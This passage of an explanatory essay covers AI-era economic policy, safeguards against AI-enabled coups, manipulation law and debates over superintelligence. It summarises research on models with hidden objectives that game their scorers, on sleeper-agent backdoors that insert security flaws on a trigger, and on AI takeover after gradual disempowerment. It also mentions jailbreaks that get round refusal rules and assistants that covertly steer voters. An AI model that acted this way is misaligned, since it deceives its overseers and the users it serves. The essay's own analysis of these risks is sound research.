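Sperling's main precedent is Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, in which the US government hired unemployed people during the Depression. Young men who joined one of its programmes, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a job does more good than the same amount of money given as cash. The Depression involved a shortage of demand, and private employers eventually wanted those workers back. If AI kept getting better at the work that displaced people used to do, their public jobs might have to be permanent.

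Public jobs cost more per person than cash, as Roosevelt's aides warned him. If each job cost $50,000 a year in wages, training and supervision, employing five million people would cost $250 billion a year, while sending each of them $12,000 would cost $60 billion. But the jobs would cost far less than a basic income for every adult, and the public would get useful care and teaching in return. Not everyone can do such work, so the government would still need to pay cash to some people.

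### Shared ownership

A third approach, *universal basic capital*, would give each person a stake in companies, especially AI companies. This would counter the shift of income from workers to a small number of owners. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare it with a basic income. They point out that the value of people's stakes would grow automatically with the capital stock, whereas owners could lobby to make basic income payments grow more slowly than their profits. They add that people must not be able to sell their stakes, because the rich would soon own many of them.

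*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in those companies. For example, a fund with $2 trillion of shares that paid out 4% a year would give each of 340 million Americans about $235 a year. To pay every adult $12,000 a year, the fund would need to be about 40 times as large. Shared ownership would therefore do little for someone who loses a job next year, but it could be worth a great deal if AI companies came to earn much of the country's income.

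Alaska has run something similar since 1982. The state invests part of its oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,606 in 2019. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce total employment. But even a popular payment from a public fund can be cut. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor cut the dividend by about half.

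### Taxing capital and compute

Governments would have to fund cash payments or jobs just as their main source of revenue, taxes on labour, was shrinking. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). The table shows the problem for an invented economy with a total income of 100.

| | Labour income | Capital income | Tax on labour | Tax on capital | Revenue |
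|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 40 | 30% | 15% | 24 |
| After, same tax rates | 40 | 60 | 30% | 15% | 21 |
| After, higher tax on capital | 40 | 60 | 30% | 20% | 24 |

At the old tax rates, the economy would have to grow by about 14% to bring in as much revenue as before. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this for the European Union, where labour is also taxed more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% bigger, but the public deficit still rises by nearly one percentage point of output. This result assumes that people want more health care and education as they get richer. If governments provided no more of these services than before, the deficit would fall by 1.5 points. The model has no unemployment, so it leaves out the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs.

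A tax on compute would raise money and slow automation. In the earlier example, an employer could replace an accountant by renting compute for $30,000 a year. A 10% tax would raise the cost to $33,000, so an accountant who cost $32,000 would keep the job. But the tax would also make AI more expensive for a hospital that used it to help doctors, and companies might build their data centres in another country.

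Korinek and Lockwood oppose such a tax for now, comparing it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would tax what people buy, including AI services, and exempt the AI that businesses use in production. Owners of capital would then pay when they spent their profits. A tax on spending would raise little from AI companies that reinvested nearly everything, so Korinek and Lockwood would consider taxing the resources AI systems accumulate if those systems ever ran companies by themselves. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI could become worthwhile sooner, when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

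Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on AI services to bring in less over time. Software is easy to copy, so they think most of the income will eventually go to the owners of chips and robots. A broad tax on capital would cover those owners, but it needs international cooperation because capital moves abroad much more easily than workers do.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options that range from a water fee for data centres to public ownership. A bill in the House of Representatives, described by Osmonbekov, would tax large AI companies at 3% of their revenue or 2% of the value of their tokens (the small units of text that models process), whichever raised more. The rate would go up if unemployment rose above 5%, and the money would pay for jobs in building and care. If AI services brought in $500 billion a year, a 3% tax would pay for 300,000 jobs at $50,000 each, which would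 help but fall far short of five million.

### Safeguards against a seizure of power

The three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup (AI loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties and exclusive access) each suggest a safeguard. The most direct is a rule that AI must not put loyalty to any person above the law. A government could require military AI to refuse clearly illegal orders, and require several officials to approve any change to its instructions. This would restore a check that is lost when AI replaces soldiers who might have refused such orders.

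Rules that tell AI models to refuse to help with power grabs exist mainly as company policy. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids the model to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, rules out using them for mass surveillance or to weaken people's participation in civic life. But each company can rewrite its own document, and Anthropic's applies to its general-access models but not to all of its specialised ones. US soldiers can face trial for obeying a clearly illegal order, but no US law appears to require military AI to refuse one. The EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses.

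There is little evidence on how well these rules would restrain a determined government. Jailbreaks can get around them, and a government with access to a model can retrain it. A strict rule might also make a model refuse a lawful order in an emergency, and it would give power to whoever decided what counted as illegal.

Audits can check AI models for hidden loyalties. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to secretly exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They then challenged four teams to discover this goal. Three teams did, but the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Auditors may therefore need access to a model's inner workings and training data, which companies are reluctant to share for fear of leaks.

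Even then, a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances could be hard to find. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), another study from Anthropic, describes a model that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and an auditor who never mentioned 2024 might have missed it.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and lets the European Commission run its own evaluations. A 2025 California law protects employees of leading AI companies who report catastrophic risks. Neither law specifically requires a search for hidden loyalties.

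Exclusive access is the easiest of the three to reduce, at least technically. Companies could give courts, legislators, opposition parties and newspapers access to models as strong as those that executives and presidents use. People outside the small group could then check its claims and look for signs of a plot. To limit misuse, a company could keep the model on its own computers and monitor requests. As of December 2026, access depends mostly on what companies choose to release and, in the United States, on growing government control over releases. That control does not help courts or the opposition keep up with a president.

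Surveillance needs separate rules because it is already possible. The AI Act bars police in the EU from using live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally requires a court or an independent authority to approve each use. Beraja and colleagues studied how facial recognition makes protest easier to suppress in China, and these limits block that use. They also deny police a tool that could help them solve ordinary crimes.

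### Competition law

Competition law can stop one company from getting so far ahead that nobody can check it. Authorities can already block mergers, ban exclusive deals and sometimes break companies up. In September 2025 a US judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini assistant, but the government had brought the case in October 2020. A court case that takes five years can't do much about a company that extends its lead within months. Blocking a merger is quicker, though companies can avoid the need to merge by hiring a rival's staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection. Britain's competition authority investigated that deal and cleared it.

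More competition also gives companies less time to test their models. And competition law can protect powerful companies. If newspapers agreed together on what AI companies must pay for their articles, they might be breaking the law against price-fixing. Vincent and colleagues want governments to create exemptions so that journalists, researchers and artists can bargain as a group over the use of their work. This would make it harder for AI companies to capture the value of information that others paid to produce. They think it would work better than regulation alone, because AI companies have a lot of political influence and regulators in different countries struggle to coordinate. But newspapers can't bargain over articles that a developer has already copied, unless courts back them.

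### Europe's rules on political adverts

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, restricts two steps of micro-targeting, collecting personal data and delivering each message to the people it suits. A campaign may target online adverts with personal data only if people provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to this use, and it may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion, ethnicity or political opinions. Each advert must show who paid for it, and online adverts must go into a public archive, where journalists can look for contradictory promises.

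Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, saying the rules were unworkable or created too much legal uncertainty. This stopped targeted political adverts on their services more completely than the regulation required, but it also stopped honest adverts. A new party can no longer pay to reach voters on those services, while an established party with a million followers can still post for free. The archive is also less useful, because campaigns have moved to ordinary posts and private messages that it may not cover.

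The regulation may not have prevented much manipulation. In the experiments described earlier, personal data made AI only slightly more persuasive, and a chatbot can get the information it needs during the conversation. It is also less clear how the rules would apply to a company that slanted its own assistant's answers without anyone paying for it.

### When manipulation is illegal

Article 5 of the AI Act covers manipulation by AI more directly. It has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a system to be illegal under its rules on manipulation, three things must be true:

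1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially. For manipulative techniques, this means impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they choose something they otherwise wouldn't have.
3. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

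A chatbot that tricked a pensioner out of their savings would clearly meet all three conditions. A companion app that made a user feel guilty about leaving would probably meet the first, but a few extra minutes of chat is not significant harm. A regulator would have a stronger case if the app kept a lonely teenager awake every night.

An assistant that secretly promoted a basic income might escape the ban, because it could decide a close election without seriously harming any individual user. The law also covers harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that voters as a group had been harmed, but that harm would be hard to prove. A lower threshold for harm would catch more manipulation, though it could also catch ordinary advertising and honest persuasion.

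Each month, a regulator could at least repeat Timoneda's test of assistants with fictional users and publish the results, which would make steering harder to hide. A company might learn to recognise the test accounts, so the regulator would also need access to the assistant's instructions.

### Labels and lessons

The AI Act also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, as two US states do for campaign texts. A label stops an AI from passing as a person, but it doesn't seem to make the message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points on average,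 and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly 95% of the people who saw one believed it.

This result is less discouraging than it looks, because people have no reason to ignore a good argument just because AI wrote it. Labels could matter more against a swarm of fake residents, which deceives people about how many others agree. But criminals and foreign propagandists won't label their messages, and readers may trust unlabelled messages more.

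Teaching people about AI is an alternative, but a short lesson may not be enough. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Puppart and Aru gave some high school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it goes wrong. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Students accepted the wrong suggestions 52% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. Those who had read it also ignored more of the correct suggestions. The lesson seems to have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT without helping them tell which suggestions were wrong. This result may not apply to political arguments, and a full school course might do better, but such a course would take years to reach most voters.

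### Fast change and self-interested governments

Some of these policies would be too slow if AI improved very quickly, and others depend on the goodwill of the people they are supposed to restrain.

| Policy | If the harm arrives within a year or two | If the government is the one gaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Can start within weeks | It can withhold them from opponents |
| Public jobs | Can start within months | It can reserve them for supporters |
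| Shared ownership | Too slow, unless a fund already owns the shares | It may control companies through the fund |
| Rules for government AI | Work only if they are already in place | It can change or ignore them |
| Audits and wider access | Help if auditors already have access | Help if courts and others have access too |
| Competition law | Usually too slow | It can merge the rivals instead |
| Limits on manipulation | Bans apply at once, but cases take years | It can choose whom to prosecute |

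Governments can deliver payments and jobs quickly if they want to. In 2020 the United States began paying pandemic relief to households within three weeks of passing the law. In the winter of 1933 to 1934, a New Deal agency hired about four million people in just over two months. Hiring carers and teachers would take longer, because they need more training than manual labourers.

An automatic tax increase, like the one in the House bill, doesn't require a new vote. But the bill's trigger is the unemployment rate, which hardly moves if people give up looking for work. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs would be a better trigger.

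Policies that reduce poverty can also make citizens more dependent on the government. If most people lived on a monthly government payment, a ruler could threaten to stop it, much as rulers of oil states can buy support. A public fund with half the voting shares in the leading AI companies would also give the government influence over the most capable models. Non-voting shares would avoid this. Individual accounts protected by the courts would be harder to take away than a payment that parliament sets each year. Neither safeguard would stop a ruler whom the courts could no longer restrain.

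The most useful safeguards against such a ruler are those that several independent groups can operate without the ruler's permission. A court can use its own AI to check the government's claims, an employee can warn a newspaper about an AI system's hidden loyalty, and a foreign regulator can publish an audit. These groups need access, legal protection and technical skill beforehand, because a government already seizing power would have no reason to provide them.

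## How do these concerns relate to fears of superintelligence?

People disagree about whether fear of superintelligence helps or hinders efforts to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and manipulation. Four positions are common, and a person can hold more than one of them:

- Talk of superintelligence distracts people from the harm AI is already doing.
- Superintelligence would be so much worse that the lesser harms hardly matter.
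- The lesser harms would make it harder for society to control stronger AI.
- The lesser harms would remain even if stronger AI always obeyed its operators.

### Does talk of superintelligence distract people?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. It compared warnings about extinction to a magician's sleight of hand, and argued that they help technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) replies that society can deal with both kinds of risk, and that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

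In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk makes the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

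The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed their ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, could be chance |
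| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (May), could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

The fall of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. People also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

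This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about jobs or misinformation. But participants could rate every risk highly, whereas parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited money. The experiments can't rule out distraction among parliaments and funders. *Nature*'s claim about regulation is also untested. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments in arguing that one fear about AI usually reinforces another. The rise of 0.18 points in February fits that idea, but the evidence for it weakened in June.

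Talking about immediate harms may get people's attention better than warning about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and conclude that concern rises more when the subject is closer to everyday life, such as jobs or mental health. Campaigners who fear superintelligence may therefore have good reason to talk about unemployment.

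### Would superintelligence make the other harms unimportant?

Unemployment would matter little if superintelligence killed everyone. The scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), treat that danger as urgent. El Louadi (2025), a critic, summarises both in *Humanity in the Age of AI* as claiming that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade.

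Even a small chance of extinction would deserve a lot of attention, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. But that is no reason to ignore other harms. An employment ministry, for example, can do a lot for people who lose their jobs and very little to make superintelligence safe. As El Louadi explains, the prediction of extinction also depends on AI rapidly improving itself, then becoming superintelligent and turning out to have lethal goals. If any of these doesn't happen, the lesser harms could be the worst that AI does.

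The comparison also depends on the lesser harms being temporary. A country can recover from high unemployment, or tax its richest citizens, as long as its people can still change the government. Groups with little bargaining power have won rights before, which partly answers the argument that rulers respect people only while they need people's labour. Britain, for example, ended its slave trade at great cost to itself, largely because many of its people came to think the trade was wrong. But the campaigners were able to organise, and politicians cared what the public thought. A small group that used AI to watch and police everyone else might be able to ignore public pressure indefinitely.

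Manipulation seems less likely to do permanent damage by itself. A company could train a narrow system to manipulate people very well, since millions of users would provide feedback and human psychology changes slowly. But people often avoid things they know to be addictive, and they could use AI to filter out manipulative messages as they now filter spam. Politicians would be obvious targets, which gives them a reason to act quickly. Propaganda could still do lasting harm if it helped someone take power and nobody could then remove them.

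Power concentration is the most likely of the three harms to become permanent. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses a definition of existential catastrophe that includes a permanent, dystopian dictatorship as well as extinction. A permanent dictatorship would probably require AI much more capable than today's, but the AI would not need aims of its own.

### Would a weakened society lose control of stronger AI?

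Bales argues that several moderate harms could together leave society unable to deal with any of them. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated cyberattacks could exhaust public services, as Covid did in Britain. Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so they might see less need to act. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

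Bales thinks this would also make it easier for AI to take over. If companies and governments had already handed most decisions to AI, a process Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, a power-seeking system would have less left to seize. It could then succeed with less ability than it would need today. People would also be slower to recognise the danger and agree on a response.

Bales aims to show only that this is plausible, and deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong. The harms could also offset one another. He acknowledges, for example, that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that reduced other risks. There is little sign so far of the process he describes. US unemployment is 4%, and AI propaganda has had no proven effect on an election.

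Concentrated power only partly fits this argument, because it could make stronger AI easier to control. One government in charge of every AI company could stop a dangerous project with a single order, while twenty independent companies would all have to agree to stop. But if that government decided to go ahead with the project, nobody else could stop it.

### Would obedient AI solve the problem?

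If researchers found a way to make any AI, however capable, do exactly what its operator wanted, the AI would no longer seize power for reasons of its own. But employers could still replace their staff with it, and a president could still use it against opponents. Hadshar lists routes to extreme power concentration in *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing her article on the subject, and none of them requires AI to disobey anyone.

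This position has the best evidence of the four, because facial recognition that works as intended already helps Chinese police suppress protest. Reliable obedience could even make a coup more likely, because plotters could trust their AI. But the outcome would depend on whom the AI obeyed, since a government that wanted to share AI's benefits could do that much more effectively with obedient AI.

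A reader of Hadshar's article objected that it left out the best remedy, a ban on superintelligence until developers know how to make it safe. Hadshar replied that power could become dangerously concentrated without superintelligence, so governments might have to ban AGI, which might mean stopping AI development quite soon. Another reply was that the choice between the two bans makes little difference, because AGI could quickly produce superintelligence by automating AI research, so any effective ban would have to cover both.

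If that is right, the ban would also prevent a ruler from replacing nearly all soldiers and officials with AI. But it would do nothing about facial recognition, phishing or chatbots that slant their answers. AI that could do most office work might also fall just below the limit.

### How much time is there?

The lesser harms have more time to develop if superintelligence is a long way off. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, thinks it is close. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding counts as fully automated when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group shortened its forecasts slightly in its next update and sharply in November. Its forecasters then thought AI able to replace the best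 human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

On that timetable, slow-building harms would still be small when superhuman AI arrived. In the earlier example of two families whose capital grows by 6% and 4% a year, the richer family's tenfold lead would become 10.4-fold after two years and about 16-fold after 25. Mass unemployment could also take longer than two years to develop, because firms need time to reorganise.

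But Bales points out that even a short intermediate period may matter. Whoever ran the leading companies and governments in 2027 might decide who controlled superhuman AI, and a coup can happen in a few days. Superhuman AI would not end unemployment or power concentration either, and it could make both much worse when governments had had little time to prepare.

If superhuman AI is decades away, wealth could accumulate in few hands and citizens could lose their influence before it arrives, but governments would also have time to notice and correct their mistakes. A public fund that buys shares in AI companies would be most useful then, because it needs years to grow. Giving courts and opposition parties access to strong models makes sense whether superhuman AI arrives soon or decades from now. The economists whom Karger and colleagues questioned gave the study's rapid scenario only a 14%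 chance by 2030, so a government would be unwise to plan for just one timetable.

### When restricting AI concentrates power

The discussion of Hadshar's article also raised a conflict between remedies. If very capable AI made biological weapons cheap, governments might have to keep that AI from most people and stop anyone else from building it. Deterrence works for nuclear weapons partly because few countries have them, and it could fail against thousands of armed groups. But a government powerful enough to enforce these restrictions could abuse that power. Hadshar agreed that some concentration of power was probably necessary, but was unsure how much.

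The US government faced a milder version of this conflict in 2026. In April Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, which criminals could exploit. In June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of the most capable models. According to IAPS, a think tank, the order lets the government use a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, and lets the government help choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

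Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. The same day, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure. Wider releases followed in July.

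It is unclear how much misuse these restrictions prevented. They may have given defenders time to fix flaws before attackers could use the models to find them. But Alex Stamos, a security expert quoted by O'Brien, reviewed an analysis of Fable and found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the review exempts open-weight models from US companies. Criminals can also download Chinese open-weight models, so restricting the best private models may delay misuse by only a few months.

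The restrictions gave the government more power over who can use the strongest AI. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, describes officials choosing which companies and other organisations could use new models, a decision that developers used to make. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, but critics on the right and the left call the system de facto licensing in reports including FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

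The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives the hypothetical example of an administration that lets the Republican Party, but not the Democratic Party, use a new model before an election. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Some critics, including Transformer in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, suspect that the government was punishing Anthropic, which had quarrelled with it over military uses of Claude. The limits on OpenAI suggest that this was not the only motive.

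Secrecy makes such suspicions hard to check. The government finished the rules for its review in August but did not publish them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models the rules cover. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large AI companies had seen the rules by September, but open-source developers largely had not. A review meant to limit misuse could therefore also protect the biggest companies from competition. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government agreed to release documents about the review after a lawsuit, but then withheld key ones.

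The US government's AI testing centre is also a weak check. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research, and has been told to report informally to the White House. Supporters of the new reporting arrangement think it could bring the centre more influence and money, but it also lets the White House suppress unwelcome findings more easily.

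A government can restrict a dangerous model without leaving the decision to one person. The Center for American Progress accepts that presidents may need to block a model temporarily, but wants them to disclose their reasons, and wants courts and Congress to be able to overrule them. Someone in the discussion of Hadshar's article suggested keeping the strongest AI in few hands while giving elected representatives a say in its goals. These checks would have to work quickly, because if a court took a year to lift an unjustified ban, the president's preferred company could get far ahead. Judges might also need to examine secret evidence about what a model can do, since publishing it could help the attackers the ban was meant to stop.
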